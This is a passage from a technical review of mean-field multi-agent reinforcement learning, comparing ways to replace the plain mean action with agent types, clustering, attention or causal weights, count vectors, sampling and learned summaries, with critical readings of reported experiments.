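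The battle-gathering game adds food, which gives an agent a reward of 80 once repeated attacks have worn down the food's resistance. The multi-type method again performed best, and its training levelled off after about 1,500 games, compared with about 1,800 for the other methods.

### Finding types from past actions

In the third game, predators and prey, the types have to be worked out during play. Two groups of 45 predators hunt two groups of 90 prey, which are faster but can't attack at a distance. The program records every agent's last few actions and, at each step, sorts the agents with k-means clustering, which places k centre points among the records and repeatedly moves each one to the average of the records nearest to it. Each cluster becomes a type.

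This time, the methods swapped groups every 200 games over an 800-game playoff, so the results did not depend on which group a method was first assigned. The multi-type method still won more games than any other, but by a smaller margin than in the other two games. It did no better than the other methods during the first 600 training games.

Clustering neighbours by their past actions is easy with predators and prey, because prey mostly move and predators mostly attack, but it can fail in other games. In the four-team battle, an ally and an enemy who are both attacking have similar records and could land in the same cluster. Their actions would then be averaged together, which the types were meant to prevent. In the example of the agent with four spinning neighbours, all four spin at random, so their past actions don't show which two the agent should match and which two it should avoid. Types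 have to reflect how neighbours affect the agent, and similar behaviour only roughly indicates this.

A low deviation can be misleading. Suppose the program clusters four neighbours by their latest action alone, with one cluster for A and one for B. Every member of a cluster then took the same action, so the deviation is 0. But the type means are always (1, 0) and (0, 1), whether three neighbours took A or only one did, so they give the agent less information than the plain average would. The error bound doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the types are fixed before anyone acts. Clustering by a longer record of actions reduces the problem, since the latest action then has little influence on the clusters.

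K-means also numbers its clusters arbitrarily, so "type 1" could mean predators at one step and prey at the next. The pseudocode has no step to prevent this, but matching each new cluster to the nearest old one would solve it.

### Groups that change during play

Zheng and colleagues take clustering further with their bi-level method. They criticise the multi-type method for relying on prior knowledge of the types and ignoring the actions of other groups. This is only partly fair, because the predator-prey version of the multi-type method finds its own types, and the multi-type Q-function receives every type's mean action. But the bi-level method replaces the raw action record with a richer input that is still small.

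A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data into a few numbers and then rebuild it, produces a short description of each agent from its state, observations and action. The network is trained to rebuild the agent's state and action from the description, and to predict from the description and state how valuable the next state will be. Training on this prediction encourages similar descriptions for agents whose actions have similar consequences. Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, this one encodes each agent as a probability distribution, which Zheng and colleagues expect to filter out random differences. At fixed intervals during play, k-means sorts the agents into new groups by their descriptions.

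Each agent then receives two averages. One is the plain mean action of the neighbours in its own group. The other combines the mean actions of all the other groups, with weights that the network learns:

$$\tilde a_m=\frac{1}{W_m}\sum_{n\neq m}w_{mn}\,\tilde a_n$$

Here ãₙ is the mean action of group n, w_mn is the weight that group m gives it, and W_m is the sum of the weights. With five actions, the Q-function gets ten inputs for the neighbours' actions however many groups there are, while the multi-type method would need 50 for ten groups. However, the weighted average blends the other groups' actions. If one other group only attacks, another only retreats, and the weights are 3 and 1, the average is 75% attack, the same as if both groups attacked three-quarters of the time. The method's error bound is no tighter than the one for a single average, so evidence of any advantage has to come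 from experiments.

### Scores, cost and ablations

In the 2025 retest described earlier, the bi-level method had the highest average reward at every size.

| Agents | Reward of the bi-level method | Reward per enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 397 ± 15 | 6.2 |
| 288 | 613 ± 170 | 4.3 |
| 512 | 1,189 ± 348 | 4.6 |

At 128 agents, the method beat the best of the older methods by 79, about four times the standard error with three seeds, so the lead is probably real. At the larger sizes, its leads of 47 and 170 are smaller than their standard errors of about 143 and 218. The method may well carry over better to bigger battles, but these runs can't establish that. Zheng and colleagues also didn't compare it with the multi-type method, which is the most similar to it.

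The bi-level method beat the plain mean-field methods on two other tasks. In one, 50 firefighters in fixed positions try to put out 50 burning houses. In the other, 25 pursuers gain a reward of 1 for tagging one of 50 targets and lose 0.2 for every attempt. In the firefighting task, the bi-level method only slightly outperformed GAT-MF, which learns a separate weight for each pair of agents.

The clearer advantage there was in training time and memory. Training took 18,655 seconds and 1,780 MiB, against 27,162 seconds and 2,116 MiB for GAT-MF, savings of 31% and 16%. With 50 agents, GAT-MF may compute up to 2,450 weights at each step, while attention among five groups needs only 20, so the saving should grow with the number of agents. Zheng and colleagues give no times for MF-Q, so it remains unknown how grouping compares with a plain average in training time.

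They then removed or replaced parts of the method in the battle game. The agents learned more slowly and ended with lower rewards without the learned grouping, and also when an ordinary autoencoder replaced the variational one. The number of groups mattered up to a threshold, above which adding more made little difference. They didn't test a version without attention between the groups, so the experiments don't show how much each level contributes. *SIGMA* (2026), a later method with groups, uses attention between them for a similar purpose. Summarising each group separately can weaken cooperation across groups, and the attention is meant to recover it.

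### Choosing the number of types

Other experiments suggest that the exact number of groups often matters little, unless it is very large or the task itself divides naturally into a certain number of groups. In *Learning to Collaborate by Grouping* (2023), ten agents scored highest when divided into five groups, which matched how the task was set up. *Attention-Guided Contrastive Role Representations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a method that sorts agents into roles by clustering. Its results hardly changed with the number of clusters, except possibly in a battle with only five agents, where using five clusters gave each agent its own role. The researchers suspect that this forced the agents into different strategies and made teamwork harder. The method doesn't average actions, so these results are only indirect evidence about mean actions.

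For large populations, Cont and Hu offer a rule for how the number should grow. If players differ in a single characteristic spread evenly over a range, the error from differences within groups falls as 1/K with K well-chosen groups. Balancing this against the error from finite size suggests

$$K\approx N^{1/(d+1)}$$

where d, which must be at least 3, is the number of dimensions needed to describe a player's state and action. With d = 3, ten times as many players justify fewer than twice as many groups. The formula leaves out constants, so it can't give the number itself. For any fixed K, finding the groups that minimise the error from differences is the k-means problem, applied to the players' characteristics instead of their recent actions.

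The number of groups can also be chosen from the data. *HYGMA* (2025) compares each agent's average distance to the rest of its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. A good number of groups makes the first distance much smaller than the second. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Mobility Resource Allocation with Hierarchical Adaptive Grouping* (2025) describes a method that splits a group in two when its members have drifted too far apart, provided the group is above a minimum size, and can also merge groups. A minimum size is sensible for averages too, because it prevents types with only one or two members.

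All these rules measure how similar the agents are. The swap test from the previous section is more relevant because it checks whether swapping two neighbours' actions changes the agent's best action. A good starting point is the types that the game provides, such as allies and enemies. If swapping the actions of two neighbours *within* a type often changes the agent's best action, that type needs splitting. If swapping actions *between* two types of equal standing never changes it, the two can merge, which leaves fewer inputs to learn from.

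### What a type still hides

An average for each type still doesn't show which agent of that type took which action. In the earlier example of an agent between two neighbours, if both neighbours are enemies and so belong to the same type, the agent still earns only 0.5 when exactly one of them yields. More detailed roles wouldn't help, because both enemies have the same role.

If types are based on position, so that "enemy on the left" and "enemy on the right" are separate types, each average covers one neighbour and the agent earns 1 every time. The method allows a neighbour to have different types for different agents, and Subramanian and colleagues' spinning example already groups neighbours by position. But the number of types grows quickly. Two teams, four directions and two distances make 16 types, or 80 inputs with five actions, and many of those types would be empty at any moment.

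Separate averages, like a single average, don't show how many agents were averaged. Adding the number of agents of each type as an input fixes this.

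## Replacing the plain average with weights, counts or samples

Sorting neighbours into types still treats every neighbour of a type alike, although an enemy two cells away usually matters more than one at the edge of view. One remedy keeps a single average but weights the neighbours unequally. Others replace the average with counts, a record of agents' positions and actions, a random sample of agents, or a summary that a network learns.

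### Weighted averages

A weighted mean action multiplies each neighbour's one-hot action by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\check a_i=\sum_k w_{ik}\,a_k,\qquad w_{ik}\ge 0,\quad \sum_k w_{ik}=1$$

Suppose four neighbours have weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the first attacks. The weighted share attacking is 0.7, while the plain share is 0.25. The Q-function takes the weighted mean instead of the plain one, so its input stays the same size.

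Most methods get the weights from attention. A small network takes the features of the agent and of one neighbour and returns a score, e. The program then turns the scores into weights:

$$w_{ik}=\frac{\exp(e_{ik})}{\sum_j\exp(e_{ij})}$$

Graph attention computes weights only for pairs of agents that a graph links. The scoring network trains along with the Q-network, so it tends to raise the weights of neighbours whose actions help predict the agent's value. GAT-MF, which Hao and colleagues published in 2023, uses these weights to compute its mean action, and Yang, Liu and Zhou use graph attention for agents that see only part of the map.

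GAT-MF's main drawback is that it computes a score for every linked pair of agents, which is why it trained more slowly than the grouping method in the firefighting test. Zheng and colleagues also object that it averages over a fixed set of neighbours, which doesn't suit games where agents move or die. Their results fit this objection, since GAT-MF came closest to their own method's performance in the firefighting task, where agents don't move.

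Ma and colleagues also object that attention needs the neighbours' observations as inputs, which a real robot or driver may not have. Their other objection is that attention scores measure how similar two agents' features are, so nearby agents get high weights just because they see almost the same things. Ma and colleagues found this pattern when they visualised one agent's attention weights during a battle. It isn't always a fault, because nearby agents are often the important ones in a battle.

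### Causal weights

The method that Ma and colleagues propose needs only the neighbours' last actions. It gives a neighbour more weight if the agent's policy would change a lot were everyone to act like that neighbour. At each step, the program does the following for each agent:

1. It computes the agent's policy from the plain mean action.
2. For each neighbour k, it replaces the mean action with k's own action and computes the policy again.
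3. It measures how far apart the two policies are, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Call the result Tₖ.
4. It turns these numbers into weights:

   $$w_k=\frac{T_k+\varepsilon}{\sum_j (T_j+\varepsilon)}$$

5. It computes the weighted mean action and draws the agent's action from the policy that follows from it.

The constant ε smooths the weights, and a very large ε gives back the plain average.

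Suppose an agent can advance or retreat, and retreating is worth 4x − 2 more than advancing when a share x of its neighbours attack. If one of four neighbours attacks, the plain share is 0.25 and a Boltzmann agent with β = 1 retreats 27% of the time. It would retreat 88% of the time if all of them attacked and 12% if none did. The divergence is 1.01 for the attacker and 0.08 for each of the others. With ε close to zero, the attacker's weight is 0.80 and the agent retreats 77% of the time.

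Tₖ depends only on the state, the plain mean action and the action of neighbour k, so two neighbours that take the same action always get the same weight, wherever they are. The state and the plain mean action therefore determine the weighted mean, and the weights restore none of the information lost by averaging. An ordinary MF-Q agent with a large enough network could, in principle, choose the same actions.

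The causal weights magnify rare actions that would change the agent's behaviour, which may make those actions easier to learn from. If one neighbour in twelve attacks, the plain share of attacks is 0.08, but the weighted share in the example is 0.95. This effect might explain why these agents coped better than MF-Q when the armies grew.

The magnification can also give more attackers a smaller weighted share. If four of the twelve attack, the share is 0.71, which is lower than when only one does. A larger ε restores the right order but moves the weights back towards the plain average. In the battle game, Ma and colleagues tried values of ε from 0.001 to 1, and their method beat the others at every value, although at the larger values its win rate came close to that of MF-Q.

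They also trained 20 predators to surround 40 faster prey, then tested them in games with up to 180 predators and 360 prey. Predators with causal weights earned more than those using MF-Q or attention, and their reward changed less as the number of agents grew. These predators learned to drive prey to the edge of the map and trap them there. The methods' results were closer together in a similar game in a second simulator. The table shows the average reward per predator at each step, over ten test games.

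| Predators' method | Prey's method | Reward per predator |
|---|---|---|
| Causal weights | MF-Q | 6.68 |
| Attention | MF-Q | 6.05 |
| MF-Q | Causal weights | 4.23 |
| MF-Q | Attention | 4.01 |
| Causal weights | Attention | 3.15 |
| Attention | Causal weights | 3.02 |

Both weighted methods did better than MF-Q, whether they played predator or prey. The difference between causal weights and attention is much less certain. When the two played each other, the predators' rewards were almost the same whichever method they used. Prey scored higher with causal weights (−4.23 against −11.07), but prey are also penalised for leaving a marked area, and their losses are far larger than the predators' gains would suggest. Much of the gap between the prey's scores may come from that penalty.

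### Weights and the agent between two neighbours

If an agent must step left or right between two neighbours, exactly one of which yields, the plain average of their actions is the same whichever one yields, so the agent can only guess. Weighting the neighbours' actions can restore some of the information lost in averaging, but not all of it.

Suppose an attention network always gives the left neighbour a weight of 0.7 and the right one 0.3. The weighted share of neighbours yielding is then 0.7 when the left one yields and 0.3 when the right one does. The agent can learn to step left in the first case and right in the second, which earns 1 every time instead of 0.5.

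Now suppose the network gives 0.7 to whichever neighbour yields, because that neighbour offers an opening. The weighted share is then 0.7 in both cases, so the agent again has to guess. Causal weights also fail because they depend on what a neighbour did, not on which side it stood. Weights help here only if the agent can tell from the average which neighbour yielded.

Fixed unequal weights could in theory let the average preserve each neighbour's action. If four neighbours that each yield or advance have weights of 1/15, 2/15, 4/15 and 8/15, all 16 combinations of actions give different averages. But with 20 neighbours, the smallest weight in such a scheme is about one in a million, too small for a network to detect reliably.

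It is more practical to compute several averages with different weights, called heads in attention networks. One head can favour neighbours on the left and another those on the right, much like types based on position, except that the network learns the division. The weights can also depend on the action that the agent is evaluating. The average used to evaluate stepping left would then include only the left neighbour's action, and the one for stepping right only the right neighbour's.

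### Counting the neighbours

Weights always add up to 1, so a weighted average, like a plain one, can't show whether an agent has four neighbours or forty. The count vector keeps the number of neighbours. In the Organization task, the joint action (self, self, group, group) becomes (2, 2, 0), meaning two workers chose self, two chose group and none chose balance.

With N neighbours and A actions, the number of possible count vectors is

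$$\binom{N+A-1}{A-1}$$

A worker in a firm of 100 has 99 colleagues. If each colleague has three actions, there are 5,050 possible count vectors, compared with about 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ joint actions. For a fixed number of actions, the number of count vectors grows as a polynomial in N. With five actions, going from 20 neighbours to 40 multiplies the number of count vectors by about 13 and the number of joint actions by 95 trillion.

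Counts give more information than shares only when the size of the neighbourhood varies, as in the earlier examples of the crate and the firm that hires and fires.

Agents without a clear view of the others' actions need a probability for each count vector. He et al. compute these probabilities by adding the other agents one at a time. Suppose one agent chooses group with probability 0.8, another chooses it with probability 0.5, and both otherwise choose self. After the first agent, the probability of one group chooser is 0.8 and of none is 0.2. Adding the second gives 0.4 for two group choosers, 0.5 for one and 0.1 for none. For 99 other agents with three actions, this takes only about 500,000 multiplications. The procedure skips agents that take no action, so the count vector is defined even when nobody acts.

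A network trained on counts from at most 20 neighbours may respond badly to a count of 100, whereas shares always lie between 0 and 1. If the network receives the shares and the number of neighbours as separate inputs, only the number of neighbours can fall outside the training range. Neither version shows which neighbour took which action, or where.

### Recording where the neighbours were

If an attack matters only at close range, the program can record the share of agents in each combination of state and action:

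$$F(s,a)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{s_k=s,\ a_k=a\}$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The Q-function then receives different inputs for two nearby attackers and two attackers out of reach, whereas the mean action is the same in both cases.

Carmona and Laurière stress that using the population's distribution is more than a way to shrink the problem, because the distribution becomes part of the state on which decisions depend. A Q-table therefore needs entries for every distribution that could occur. With n agents, the size of the table grows roughly as

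$$n^{|S||A|}$$

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions of one agent. This is a polynomial in n, but its exponent can be enormous. With two distances and five actions there are ten combinations, and 20 neighbours can form about 10 million distributions, compared with 10,626 mean actions. On a six-by-six grid with four moves there are 144 combinations, and just eight agents can form about 5.6 trillion distributions.

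A neural network doesn't need the table, because it can take one input for each of the 144 combinations. But most of those inputs are zero at any moment, and the network needs training examples with enough different distributions to learn how each input affects the value. It usually helps to record only the distinctions that affect the reward, such as "in range" and "out of range".

### Learning with a sample of the agents

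Another way to shrink the table is to leave out most of the agents. *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Karmarkar and Qu, 2024) does this with an algorithm called SUBSAMPLE-MFQ. It applies to one global agent, such as a dispatcher, and n local agents, such as robots, that work towards the same reward.

In the learning phase, the program picks k of the n local agents and computes a Q-table for them, ignoring the rest. For every entry, a simulator draws m possible next states, and the program sets the entry to the reward plus γ times the value of the best joint action in each of those states, averaged over the m states. It repeats this until the values settle. The table can list the k agents separately or use their distribution over states and actions.

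After training, the global agent draws k local agents at random at every step and looks up its best action given their states. Each local agent draws k − 1 others, looks up the best plan for itself and that sample, and carries out its own part. The agents' plans may not match because they draw different samples, but the error bound accounts for this mismatch.

The method works because a random sample of a given size estimates a large population about as well as a small one. If half the agents are in a certain state, the share in a sample of 25 is typically off by 0.1, and in a sample of 100 by 0.05, whether there are ten thousand agents or a million. Anand and colleagues prove that with a sample of k agents, the gap between the learned policy and the best one is at most of order 1/√k, ignoring logarithmic factors, however large the total number of agents n is.

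The constants in this guarantee are large. Take γ = 0.95, rewards of up to 1, four states and five actions per local agent, and a very large population. The bound on the gap falls below 20, the largest possible total reward, only when k reaches about 13,000. Halving the bound takes four times as many sampled agents, and with 20 combinations of state and action, that multiplies k^(|S||A|) by about a trillion. Anand and colleagues point out that k can grow as slowly as the logarithm of n, which makes the computation exponentially faster than using all the agents. But if k grows that slowly, going from a thousand agents to a million reduces the bound by only about 30%.

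### What the sampling guarantee assumes

The local agents must be interchangeable, although the state can include an agent's type. The learning phase needs a simulator that can start from any state, and Anand and colleagues also give a version that learns from recorded data. The most restrictive assumption is about the reward, which must be a global term plus an average of separate terms, one for each local agent:

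$$r(s,a)=r_g(s_g,a_g)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}r_l(s_i,s_g,a_i)$$

Here s_g and a_g are the global agent's state and action. Each local agent's reward term and next state depend only on its own state and action and on the global state, so local agents influence each other only through what the global agent does. This might fit a dispatcher sending robots around a warehouse, but it doesn't fit drivers on a shared road, because each driver's travel time depends directly on what the other drivers do.

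Sampling also works poorly for tasks that depend on one rare action. In the telegram puzzle with 20 people, if exactly one of the 19 others sends, a sample of five of them includes the sender only 26% of the time. Otherwise, the agent sees nobody sending and has reason to send a second telegram.

### The two sampling experiments

Anand and colleagues tested the algorithm on two small tasks. In one, constrained exploration, the global agent moves up and down a six-by-six grid and guides eight local agents that earn rewards partly for staying in line with it. Anand and colleagues describe the task as a model of robots cleaning up a warehouse after shelves have collapsed. The reward rose steadily as k, the number of sampled agents, increased to eight, but it was only slightly lower with smaller samples. The experiment must have relied on some shortcut, because a full table for all eight agents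 would have hundreds of trillions of entries, far more than the server's 12 GB of memory could hold.

The other task is based on the Gaussian Squeeze. In the original, the reward follows a bell curve in the group's total, so it isn't an average of separate terms and breaks the algorithm's main assumption. The experiment therefore used a different reward. Each controller i has between one and four vehicles in its lane, sᵢ, and chooses a number aᵢ from 0 to 4. The global state s_g is the average of the lanes, rounded up, and each controller contributes

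$$r_l=s_i\,e^{-(s_i-s_g)^2/4}-\max\{s_i,a_i\}$$

With eight controllers, computing time rose steeply with k. With 50 controllers, total reward rose with k, and Anand and colleagues report that the algorithm outperformed mean-field value iteration in both time and reward. The advantage in reward is surprising, since mean-field value iteration is the k = n case and should give the best result.

The task as described is also too easy to test what sampling loses. A controller's choice doesn't affect the next state, and it enters the reward only through the last term. Choosing 0 is therefore always best, so an agent can act perfectly without knowing anything about the other controllers. Either the program differs from the description or the rise in reward has little to do with better information. For now, the main support for sampling is the proof. A stronger test would use a game in which the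 global agent's best action depends on how the local agents are spread out.

### Learning what to average

All the summaries so far require someone to choose in advance what to record. Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations*, instead train a network to find the summary. They test this on a routing game based on supply chains, in which each agent ships goods from one of five origins to one of five destinations. The goods pass through one of four nodes in a first layer and then one of four in a second.

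The agent's state is its origin and destination, which gives 25 possibilities, and its action is the choice of two nodes, which gives 16. The full distribution over states and actions therefore has 400 entries. But an agent's reward depends on the others only through the traffic on the links that it uses. The time to cross a link that carries a share z of the agents is

$$\ell(z)=\tau+\alpha\,\frac zc+\beta\Big(\frac zc\Big)^2$$

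where c is the link's capacity and τ, α and β are constants that differ between links. The network has 20 + 16 + 20 = 56 links, so 56 numbers are enough to describe the whole population.

A plain average doesn't give the load on all 56 links. Suppose each agent is represented by a one-hot list of its origin, destination and action. If one agent starts from origin 1 and another from origin 2, and one goes through node 1 and the other through node 2, the average is the same whichever agent took which node, even though the traffic uses different links. The average gives the load on the 16 middle links but not on the 40 outer ones, because it doesn't record which starting point went with which route.

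Makkar and colleagues fix this by changing the order of operations. A shared network, f, turns each agent's state and action into a short list of numbers, and only then does the program average:

$$\hat m=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}f(s_k,a_k)$$

If f learns to mark the three links that a route uses, its average over K sampled agents estimates the load on every link. A network applied after averaging can't recover information lost in the averaging.

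They trained several models to predict rewards from up to 200,000 records, each with a sample of up to 1,024 agents. They then solved the game that each model described and measured the exploitability of the resulting policy under the true rewards. With the most data, the models ranked in the same order on prediction error and exploitability. Models given the true link loads did best, followed by those given the learned summary, the plain average and no information about other agents. When the sample held only one agent, the learned summary lost its advantage over the plain average, as expected, because there was nothing to average.

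A model that received all 400 entries of the distribution did worse on average than the model with the learned summary, even though it had slightly more parameters and no less information. So a summary can contain everything an agent needs and still be hard to learn from. Makkar and colleagues add that a different network or longer training might change this result, which is plausible because the validation error was typically still falling when training stopped.

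The routing game lasts one step. In longer games, a summary that determines the current reward may not determine the long-run value, as Makkar and colleagues prove with a two-step example. In the first step, agents move to place A or place B, and their rewards and movements don't depend on the other agents, so the summary can be empty. In the second step, the reward for being in A rises with the share of agents there. Moving to A is therefore worth more when more of the others are about to move there too, but the first-step summary is the same either way. For this reason, the network f should learn from the full Q-learning target and not just from rewards, and it has to keep learning as the other agents' policies change.

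Makkar and colleagues don't test their method inside MF-Q, but adding it would take only a small change to the program. A shared network would take each neighbour's relative position and action, and the program would average the network's outputs and pass the result to the Q-network. For the agent between two neighbours, one output could mark "left neighbour yields" and another "right neighbour yields". The averages would then be (0.5, 0) or (0, 0.5), depending on which one yields, and the agent could use them to choose which way to step. The extra computation is one pass through a small network for each neighbour.

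### Matching the remedy to the missing information

The swap test and the retraining steps described earlier show which information an agent lacks. The table lists a remedy for each kind of missing information, including some remedies from earlier sections.

| What the agent is missing | Remedy | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Which neighbours matter most | Attention weights | A score for every linked pair, and access to the neighbours' features |
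| Whether an ally or an enemy acted | A separate average for each type | More inputs and fewer agents in each average |
| Which neighbour took which action | Types based on position, several sets of weights based on position, or a learned summary that includes positions | More inputs, many of them empty at any moment |
| Where a neighbour was when it acted | The share of agents in each combination of state and action, or a learned summary | Very many possible distributions, so more training data |
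| How many neighbours there are | A count vector, or the number of neighbours as an extra input | Unfamiliar inputs when the group outgrows its training size |
| What idle neighbours are doing | The share of agents in each situation | Someone has to choose the situations |
| What agents outside the neighbourhood did | A second average over everyone, or over a random sample | A sample can miss rare actions |
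| Nothing, but the network overlooks rare actions | Causal weights | One attacker can look more alarming than four |
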